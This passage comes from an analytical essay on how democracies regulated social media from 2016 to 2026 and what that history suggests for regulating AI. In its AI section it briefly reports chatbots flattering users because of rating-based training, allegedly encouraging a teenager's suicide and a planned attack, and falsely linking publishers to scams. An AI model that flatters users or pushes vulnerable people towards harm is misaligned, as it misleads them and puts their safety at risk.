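A later disclosure was more useful because it involved an experiment. Lawsuit documents that emerged in November 2025 described Project Mercury, in which Meta had asked randomly chosen users in 2020 to leave Facebook for a week. According to the company's summary, those users reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage. The objection is reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, but it was a reason to design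 a better experiment. Meta and the outside academics did so that same year by having both groups deactivate their accounts.

### Effects on politics

The same partnership also changed what some users saw on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 campaign. One group saw posts in chronological order, another saw no reshared posts, and a third saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. In papers published in 2023, teams led by Andrew Guess and Brendan Nyhan reported that these users' political attitudes had barely changed after three months.

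One reason may be that politics made up only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook that year. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X that focused on posts hostile to the other party. They used a browser extension, which did not need the company's cooperation, to move these posts up or down in volunteers' feeds. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a general change to the feed may hardly affect the few posts that influence how people feel about their opponents.

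Neither experiment could test whether social media has changed politics as a whole, because volunteers whose feeds were changed still heard from politicians and journalists who had adapted to everyone else's feeds. Researchers have come closer by studying the spread of whole platforms. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies of the Russian network VK and of Facebook that found more people joined protests as the platforms spread, and studies of VK and Twitter that found more hate crimes. Social media may therefore have helped people both resist governments and attack minorities.

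### The collective trap

Network effects can keep people on a platform that they would all prefer to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how common this was among American college students in 2023. They asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer then made a random offer, and only students whose price was below the offer could take part. Those students were paid the offer, so naming a higher price could not raise the payment and might mean missing an offer worth taking.

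The students answered for three situations, with these average results for current users:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits after the other participants on campus have also been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student, quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

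If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, who would pay $24 to have one, then using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24. Quitting alone would be $55 worse, or −$79. A student who can only choose between using TikTok and quitting alone will keep using it, although a campus without TikTok would be better than either.

Economists usually measure a product's benefit by how much people would need to be paid to give it up, which here is $55. That method assumes non-users lose nothing when other people use the product. But 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would also have paid something to have it switched off on campus. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

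In this sample, 60% of TikTok users would have paid to switch the app off for everyone, although about 90% wanted to be paid to quit on their own. No market offers a campus without TikTok, so the fact that people don't choose one doesn't show whether they want one. A referendum or a citizens' assembly can offer that option.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students highly valued the existence of map apps, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

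The size of the trap is less certain. Only 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Among those who agreed, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups gives about 47%, just short of a majority. For TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for a shared break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Students may like the idea of a month off together without wanting to abolish TikTok. A public body would therefore have to ask about specific rules and periods, because a general question about whether people like social media could mislead it in either direction.

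A ban on one app might also strengthen the others, and users could end up trapped on one of those instead. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, studied a proposed American ban on TikTok and found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone.

### What was knowable by 2010

Much of the best evidence came late because nobody had looked for it. The student survey used in the 2022 Facebook study included the necessary answers by spring 2008, and Facebook had listed new colleges on its front page. Economists could have produced a rougher version of the result by about 2010, though some of their statistical checks are newer. The method for measuring the collective trap dates from 1964, and by September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile.

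Experiments were also slow to start. The earliest in a list by Allcott and colleagues, from 2011, had 63 students look at either their Facebook profile or a mirror for three minutes. In another, from 2014, college women spent 20 minutes either browsing Facebook or researching ocelots. Researchers did not need Facebook's permission to pay people to stay off it for a month, so a research funder could have supported such a study years earlier.

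If researchers had done all this by 2010, they would have found a small decline in students' mental health and perhaps a widespread wish that everyone would leave together. This would have justified closer monitoring and demands for the companies' data, but probably not a ban. Nobody could yet have measured how constant access on a smartphone or TikTok's feed would affect 13-year-olds. The decline in adolescents' mental health across Western countries also became clear only later in the decade.

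To measure the effects of long-term social media use from childhood, researchers need years of data and a comparison group of people who didn't use it. Such people are now very hard to find, because teenagers in most Western countries moved their social lives online at about the same time. Facebook's early expansion gave researchers a rare comparison group because the site opened to colleges gradually, partly for lack of servers. A regulator could require a staggered release, which would delay some users' access but make a new product's effects much easier to measure.

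## Late regulation and lawsuits over social media, 2016 to 2026

Democracies began to regulate social media seriously only after 2016, when Facebook already had nearly two billion users. Scandals prompted most of the early measures, because the best experiments on mental health and politics came later.

### Laws after the scandals

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data on millions of Facebook users who had never dealt with it. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let apps read information about their users' friends. Facebook estimated that the quiz exposed the data of up to 87 million people. There is little evidence that the data changed many votes.

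The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2011 privacy settlement. That the earlier settlement made the fine possible is a good argument for modest early rules. American states settled their own claims over users' data only in August 2026, for $459 million, according to PPC Land (2026).

Germany acted earlier on illegal posts. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly illegal content and usually a week for harder cases. Fines could reach €50 million. Critics expected companies to delete anything doubtful, a concern Judge Wilkinson had raised in the Zeran case. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each received reports of more than 200,000 items under the law, and removed 27% and 11% of them, respectively. The companies did not delete everything people complained about,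 but these figures don't show how many of the removed posts were legal. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items, largely because users had trouble finding its complaint form, and the German authorities later fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the German law. It covers how companies run their platforms as well as what they remove. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and give approved researchers access to data.

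The largest platforms had to comply with the Act from August 2023. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and it issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. In April 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13, PPC Land reports. In July it issued further preliminary findings on addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Companies can contest such findings before any final decision, so nearly three years after the duties began, the Commission was still establishing what the Act required of feed design.

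Britain took even longer. Ministers proposed a law in 2019, parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. One benefit of the long debate was that free-speech campaigners had time to persuade ministers to drop a vague duty about legal content that might harm adults.

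In the United States, bills with broad support repeatedly failed. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the full House voted on neither. Congress did act quickly in 2024, when it took about seven weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but that law dealt with ownership and did not regulate the design of feeds.

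### The Oversight Board and Canada's assemblies

Meta also set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions on individual posts. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. Meta chose the first members, mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and pays for the Board through a trust. It has promised to obey the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can only give advice on wider policy, but Meta must reply to it.

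By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which had decided 20 cases and overruled the company in 14. In its best-known case, the Board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol but objected that no rule allowed an indefinite suspension. Meta then set the suspension at two years.

The Board gives users published reasons for its decisions, which Facebook's old votes did not. But Meta wrote the Board's mandate, which covers content decisions and excludes most of how the company ranks posts. The Board also has no veto over new policies. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the company afterwards for announcing the changes hastily.

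In Canada, ordinary citizens deliberated on the subject in three Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, held between 2020 and 2022. The Public Policy Forum, a think tank, and MASS LBP, a company that organises public deliberation, ran the assemblies and chose the members by lottery from across the country. The first, with 42 members, met online because of the pandemic. Members wanted an independent regulator, more openness about how platforms work, and better public education about online information.

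In February 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill to create a Digital Safety Commission and require platforms to act responsibly. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its plan for a regulator resembled what the assemblies had advised, but an expert panel and a parallel commission had made similar proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the assemblies influenced it. The assemblies had a weak mandate because a think tank had convened them and parliament had promised them nothing.

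### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further by setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. A Senate committee gave the public roughly one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. The inquiry was too short to properly examine how platforms would check ages, which turned out to be the main problem.

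The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, judged that ten services met the law's definition, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. When eSafety (2025) examined services' practices in early 2024, it found that many did little more than ask new users their age.

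Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that they had blocked more than 300,000 others by March. These totals make the rule look more effective than it was. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another.

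Surveys of children give a better picture. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children just before the rule with a follow-up of about 1,000 of them three months later. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for use with or without an account.

| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
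|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent is unaware of the child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parent supports the rule at least somewhat | 68.6% | 68.1% |

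The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share who used social media fell by only a twentieth. Assuming every child with an account used social media, the share using it without an account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%. More than half of the fall in accounts may therefore reflect children who kept watching while logged out or on someone else's account. These children may still be somewhat safer, since strangers cannot easily message a child who has no account.

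Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and fewer had used a VPN (software that hides a user's location) or got help from a parent.

Platforms that did check ages often let children try again. In a compliance report in March, eSafety found that platforms allowed unlimited attempts at face scans, according to Shepparton News. If a scan wrongly passed a 14-year-old one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, the child would have a 27% chance of passing within three tries and an 88% chance within twenty. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused the companies of "taking the mickey", and eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

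An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* found much the same. Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Three months after the rule took effect, more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the rule did not cover. Use by younger teenagers might also have risen without the rule, but the sample is too small for a reliable comparison between age groups.

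The regulator's survey found little change in children's wellbeing, and 65% of children said the rule had not affected them. This is weak evidence about whether social media harms children, because so few stopped using it. Smaller trials found a reduction in depression of 0.25 standard deviations. Even if every child who stopped had improved by that much, a four-percentage-point fall in use would have raised the average by only about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of 1,000 people to detect.

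Children's beliefs about each other changed more, which may weaken the pressure to stay on a platform because other children use it. But children also spent more time on messaging services and video games, and some moved to Reddit or Pinterest. Parents' awareness also fell, which is worrying because a child who is hiding an account may be reluctant to ask for help.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the rule by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. The comparison is fair in that a drinking age can be worthwhile even though some teenagers still get alcohol, but a shop that never asked half its young customers for identification would lose its licence. Ministers evidently saw the problem, since in June they announced plans to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million.

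In December 2026 Meta said the rule had affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. This figure also counts accounts, so it does not show how many teenagers stopped using Meta's apps. eSafety plans to run surveys until late 2027, and the law requires an independent review within two years of the start date. Britain, France, Spain and other countries have moved towards similar laws. If those laws start at different times, researchers will regain some comparison groups.

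### The Los Angeles verdict

Section 230 had usually protected social media companies from lawsuits in the United States, so lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley challenged the platforms' design instead of what users posted. In a five-week trial in Los Angeles, they argued that features such as endless feeds and autoplay had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health.

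In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reports that Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

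In early June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within a week, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies had argued during the trial that the case extended to content that Section 230 protects. Their argument has some merit, because an endless feed of dull posts would not keep anyone's attention for long. But autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so a court can reasonably treat it as the company's own conduct.

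Meta also says that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The jury had to find only that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in one person's case, so the verdict is not evidence of how social media affects the average teenager.

A jury partly resembles a mini-public. The court calls local residents by lottery, although the lawyers can reject some of them, and the jurors hear both sides at length before they deliberate. These jurors spent far longer on the evidence than most citizens' assemblies do, and their verdict had legal force. But they could decide only whether the companies had wronged one woman and how much the companies should pay her, and had no power to set terms for how a feed should work.

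### The settlement of August 2026

State governments could demand changes in design. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case brought by the state. A group of other states began investigating after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 on what Meta knew about Instagram and teenage girls. They sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public, used features that encouraged compulsive use, and illegally collected data on children under 13. A federal judge later allowed much of the consumer-protection case to proceed, according to FindLaw.

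The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled the following week with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied any wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18.

| Feature | New default on Facebook and Instagram |
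|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours in total |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6am |
| Notifications | None from 10pm to 7am or during school hours |
| Likes and reactions | Numbers hidden |
| Image filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | Teenagers may choose one without personalised ranking |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. An independent auditor will monitor compliance and can take concerns to the states. But messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, according to PPC Land's account of the agreement.

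The rules on checking ages are much more exact than Australia's "reasonable steps". Within a year, Meta must check the age of every user in the states concerned. Any commercial method it uses may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. A user gets at most three attempts per method in 24 hours and six in two years, which stops users from passing by trying repeatedly, as Australian children did.

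Meta will pay about $12.2 billion over ten years whatever happens. It will pay another $5 billion only if its main rivals, including TikTok and YouTube, accept equivalent limits and large payments of their own. If rivals adopt the limits, the daily limit falls to one hour on each app and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. The condition on rivals matters because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise switch to TikTok, but it also means Meta saves $5 billion if its rivals refuse.

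Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, with stricter age checks and its own two-hour limit, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the combined total of the two agreements at about $18 billion.

Calvert (2026) discusses the condition in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, an earlier article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. He sees it as an incentive for Google and TikTok to pay now rather than risk a lawsuit later. He also lists criticisms of the deal. Some people think Meta pays too little, and others fear that age checks threaten privacy and anonymity. Another objection is that the states used the settlement to get some changes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would have stopped a legislature from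 imposing.

That last criticism is the most important for democratic control. Officials and company lawyers negotiated for more than two years, and the judge signed the agreement on the day they filed it. Most of the attorneys general are elected, so voters can hold them to account, but no legislature debated whether the limit should be two hours or one. Parents and teenagers had no formal part in the decision either. However, a law made openly might have been weaker, or the courts might have struck it down.

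The payment is small for a company of Meta's size. Spread over ten years, the full $17 billion averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group, objects that the deal changes features but leaves the business of capturing attention unchanged. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the deal does not go as far as what his state had already won in court.

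Meta could have to pay more in lawsuits by individuals and school districts. There are thousands of these suits, and the settlement does not directly affect them, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). If two thousand of them ended in verdicts the size of Kaley's, the total would be $12 billion. The risk of such verdicts gives every platform a reason to reconsider its design.

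### Costly and leaky, or a working correction

The dates support the view that control came too late. A 13-year-old who joined Facebook when it opened to the public in 2006 was 33 when Meta agreed to a daily limit for teenagers. Australia's rule failed to keep many children off social media in its first months, and European regulators were still arguing with companies about duties that had applied since 2023.

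But social media was technically much easier to change than cars or Sweden's reactors. Meta can hide like counts by changing its software, and the settlement gives it only four to six months to make most of the product changes. The delay came mainly from a lack of evidence, the broad reading of Section 230 and deadlock in Congress.

Courts and legislatures responded once they had evidence, mostly about what Meta knew. The states investigated after internal documents leaked, and their case rested largely on deception and on data about young children. They did not have to prove how much social media harms the average teenager, which researchers still dispute. Without a whistleblower, the states might have started years later, so governments cannot count on correcting problems this way.

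The correction was also narrow. It went furthest for children, where the direct harms are clearest and adults largely agree that the state may intervene. Adults' feeds in the United States still rank posts by engagement, and no American public body has asked citizens whether they want that. Even the limits for teenagers may be temporary. According to PPC Land, the first set lasts five years and continues for the full ten only if Meta's rivals join. Free Speech Center quotes Sacha Haworth of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project as arguing that only Congress can make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

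## The social media lesson in the debate on AI, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the hearing that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real. Many politicians and scholars have since made the same comparison. As an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

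1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Governments could have prevented much of that harm by setting rules earlier.
3. AI resembles social media in the ways that matter.
4. AI is still new enough for rules to shape it.
5. Governments should therefore set rules for AI now.

The first two premises are weaker than Blumenthal implied. Direct harms to teenagers, such as sextortion, are common, but the largest experiment found only a small average effect on how users felt. A government that had looked hard for evidence in 2010 could have justified closer monitoring and demands for data, but probably not a ban. So even if AI closely resembles social media, the argument supports early rules on disclosure and research much better than it supports early restrictions on what companies may sell.

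### Five shared attributes

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier made the fullest case for the third premise in 2024, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. They argued that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society. Nearly three years later, some of these parallels hold up much better than others.

The first is advertising, which rewards a company for keeping people on its site. Appel (2024) observed in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that AI companies mostly sold subscriptions at the time. Subscriptions create a different incentive, because every answer uses computing power and a subscriber who stays longer pays no more. But Sanders and Schneier correctly predicted pressure to put advertisements in chatbots. OpenAI now shows them to ChatGPT users on some plans, according to *AI Chatbots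 Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026).

Surveillance is a greater worry with chatbots than with social media. A social network has to infer from clicks that someone owns a dog or feels depressed, whereas chatbot users often say so outright. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, asks what advertisements a chatbot will show to someone who has just told it a secret.

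Virality applies poorly to chatbots, since a conversation with one is private and does not spread. But AI does make it cheaper to produce material that spreads on social media. Sanders and Schneier cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Such networks are a reason to regulate how platforms handle fake accounts, and Europe's Digital Services Act already does much of this.

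Lock-in also works differently for chatbots than for social media. A Facebook user who leaves alone loses contact with friends, but a chatbot user can switch without asking anyone else to move. The user does lose the chatbot's record of their preferences, and some people also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI introduced the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained and the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours, according to *Friend or Tool?* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Facebook had kept News Feed in 2006 despite its users' protests. OpenAI may have given way faster because its users could easily go elsewhere.

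The last attribute is monopoly. Sanders and Schneier feared that OpenAI could become another Meta, but it now competes with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, among others. This is real competition, though Google and Meta were already on Sanders and Schneier's list of six companies with market values above a trillion dollars.

Appel compared the two technologies on 21 features. They share 12, including personalisation, recording of what users do, and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. Appel concluded that, for regulation, the remaining differences are mostly ones of degree.

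That is a reasonable conclusion about content moderation, the paper's main subject. Social media and AI companies both have to decide what to allow, and both face accusations of political bias. The conclusion is less convincing for addiction and lock-in. In Appel's table, chatbots lack an endless supply of content and do not connect users to each other. Endless feeds were central to the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube, and students stay on TikTok largely because other students are there.

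Chatbots can hold people's attention in other ways. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a May 2026 review in which the Center for Democracy & Technology identified 37 "dark patterns", or designs that work against the user's interests, that can apply to chatbots. One example is a chatbot that pretends to have memories or emotions.

Flattery may be the nearest equivalent to engagement ranking. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it flattered users too much. The company later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is similar to Facebook's use of the Like button.

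Some people expect AI to improve public debate by giving users expert information and moderating their views. An opinion article in the Miami Herald accepts that chatbots can improve reasoning and reduce prejudice, but argues that this depends on what companies train them to do. If so, regulators need to know how companies train and test their models.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Belli draws three lessons from social media, about outside audits, privacy and incentives. The lesson on audits adds most to the argument because platforms repeatedly restricted researchers' access to data. They began giving researchers access in the late 2010s, but no law in the United States required them to continue. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle,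 a tool for monitoring public posts, in 2024.

Like social media companies, AI developers decide what outsiders may see, and chatbots are harder to study than social networks without the company's help. Researchers can collect public posts from a social network, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Outside auditors therefore have to persuade users to donate their conversations, which is slow. Belli finds that even the most meaningful AI laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. He prefers the model of European food law, which defines "safe" and has public inspectors take samples.

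The comparison with food has limits, because laboratories have a standard test for salmonella in sausage, but no standard test exists for many risks of AI. Auditors can still be given access before safety is fully defined. An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

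Carozza and Nossel (2025), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend outside oversight of AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. They want users to be able to object to false or harmful answers and, in severe cases, reach a human being. They point out that Meta has about 80 pages of rules for posts and little more than three for its AI. They also praise Meta for submitting to outside oversight, as Board members might be expected to, but the Board never had authority over how Meta ranks posts. An AI company that copied this arrangement could likewise leave its overseers with no authority over how its models are designed.

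### Where the comparison breaks down

Social media is mainly a means of communication, but AI also writes software, helps diagnose diseases and screens job applicants, so a single law on AI has to cover very different risks. This is a reason to leave many uses to the authorities that already supervise medicine or employment, although those authorities cannot easily judge the underlying model.

AI developers have also asked for regulation much earlier than social media companies did. At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* describes Anthropic as unusual among AI companies in pushing for basic guardrails. In July 2026, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization for the most advanced models. Frazier and Walker (2026) compare it in *Scaling Laws* to FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers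 and is itself overseen by a federal agency.

But Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019, and Meta kept fighting many of the rules governments proposed. A company can sincerely want regulation and still want to choose what gets regulated. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's plan reserves the new regulator for exceptional dangers and leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law. The organisers of Asilomar similarly limited their agenda to accidents.

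Governments also see AI as a source of military and economic power, so each may fear that strict rules at home will help a rival. This fear makes it much harder for one country to slow down its most advanced research. It matters little for most consumer rules, because a country is unlikely to fall behind by, for example, requiring chatbots to tell teenagers that they are not talking to a human.

Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a pandemic engineered with its help, could not be undone. Social media companies could change their software once courts or regulators insisted, even if that took twenty years. If an AI disaster is at all likely, waiting for leaks and lawsuits would be a terrible policy. Even Adam Thierer accepts precaution against irreversible harms when they are highly probable and immediate. People disagree about whether the feared AI disasters are probable, and they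 cannot learn the answer from the history of social media.

### Section 230 and chatbots

Liability law may be the most important difference between social media and AI. Section 230 was passed before social networks existed, and it protected them only from liability for what their users wrote. A chatbot composes its own answers, and Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree it will not have similar protection.

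A company can still argue that a chatbot only rearranges other people's words in response to a user's question, much as a search engine does. The argument is strongest when the chatbot quotes a source accurately and weakest when it invents something. In 2026, a Munich court applying German law considered a case in which Google's AI summaries had confused two publishers with disreputable companies and linked them to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction, Techdirt reports.

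Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has relied on the First Amendment instead. It used this defence in a lawsuit brought by the family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

More such cases have followed. In early March 2026, a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then to kill himself, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal claims available against developers, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. Like the successful claims against Meta and YouTube, these all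 concern the company's own conduct.

An appeals court has also made Section 230 less useful to companies that do invoke it. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that a company in the western states that is denied immunity can no longer appeal until the rest of the case is over. Cope objects that this will burden small websites that merely host other people's posts. For an AI company whose claim to immunity is already doubtful, the ruling makes an expensive trial more likely.

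Legislators have therefore not repeated the decision of 1996. Courts began hearing claims about chatbots within a few years of their release, whereas judges dismissed most claims against social networks for two decades. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to be careful, but only about injuries that a claimant can trace to them, and a small effect on millions of people is unlikely to produce a lawsuit.

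### The opposite lesson

Some critics think legislators have learned the wrong lesson from social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying measures that failed. Ambrose rejects age checks for all users, time limits, warning labels and bans on chatbots for minors. Ambrose also warns of moral panic and says every wave of new technology sets off an urge to "protect the children".

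Some evidence supports this view. Australia's minimum age did little at first to keep children off social media, and the platforms' average effects on mental health were smaller than much of the public debate implied. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, shares the concern that rules to protect children from chatbots could backfire.

Ambrose still accepts that child suicides and violent shootings show a clear need for effective rules on chatbots. The report recommends disclosure of paid content, more research, and measures for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. Its main alternative to age checks is a "child flag" that parents can set once on a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block the child.

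A flag set by parents would be more private than scanning everyone's face, and a child could not avoid it by typing a false birthday. But it would do nothing for children whose parents never set it. Many Australian parents did not know that their child was still using social media, and such parents may be the least likely to set a flag. The states that settled with Meta later in August 2026 chose age checks and time limits, both of which Ambrose opposes. Their agreement sets a maximum error rate for the age checks, and Australia's law did not, so the Australian results do not show that the agreement will fail.

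Belli and Ambrose both want more research and more transparency, but they disagree about advertising. Belli thinks the business model causes much of the harm, while Ambrose opposes a ban on targeted advertisements. Evidence from chatbots could help settle this, but outsiders can't produce it without access to the companies' data.

### Comparing the delays

Governments have legislated much faster on AI than they did on social media. The table measures time for social media from 26 September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and for AI from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

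| Product and law | Adopted or signed | Years after release | Duties apply | Years after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Digital Services Act, largest platforms | October 2022 | 16.1 | August 2023 | 16.9 |
| ChatGPT: EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | 1.5 | August 2025 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT: EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | June 2024 | 1.5 | December 2027 | 5.0 |
| ChatGPT: EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | June 2024 | 1.5 | August 2028 | 5.7 |
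| ChatGPT: California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 2.8 | January 2026 | 3.1 |
| ChatGPT: New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 3.1 | January 2027 | 4.1 |

The two state laws cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

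The choice of dates makes the contrast look sharper than it was. Germany's law on illegal posts came about eleven years after Facebook's public opening, well before the Digital Services Act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Europe could respond quickly to ChatGPT largely because it already had a bill under discussion.

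Counting in years may also be misleading, because ChatGPT spread much faster than Facebook. OpenAI reported more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024, the month the AI Act came into force. Facebook had about 200 million users in April 2009. Measured by users, the AI Act came about as early as a Facebook law in 2009 would have. That is still far earlier than 2022, but Facebook already had News Feed and the Like button by April 2009.

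### Early laws that changed before they applied

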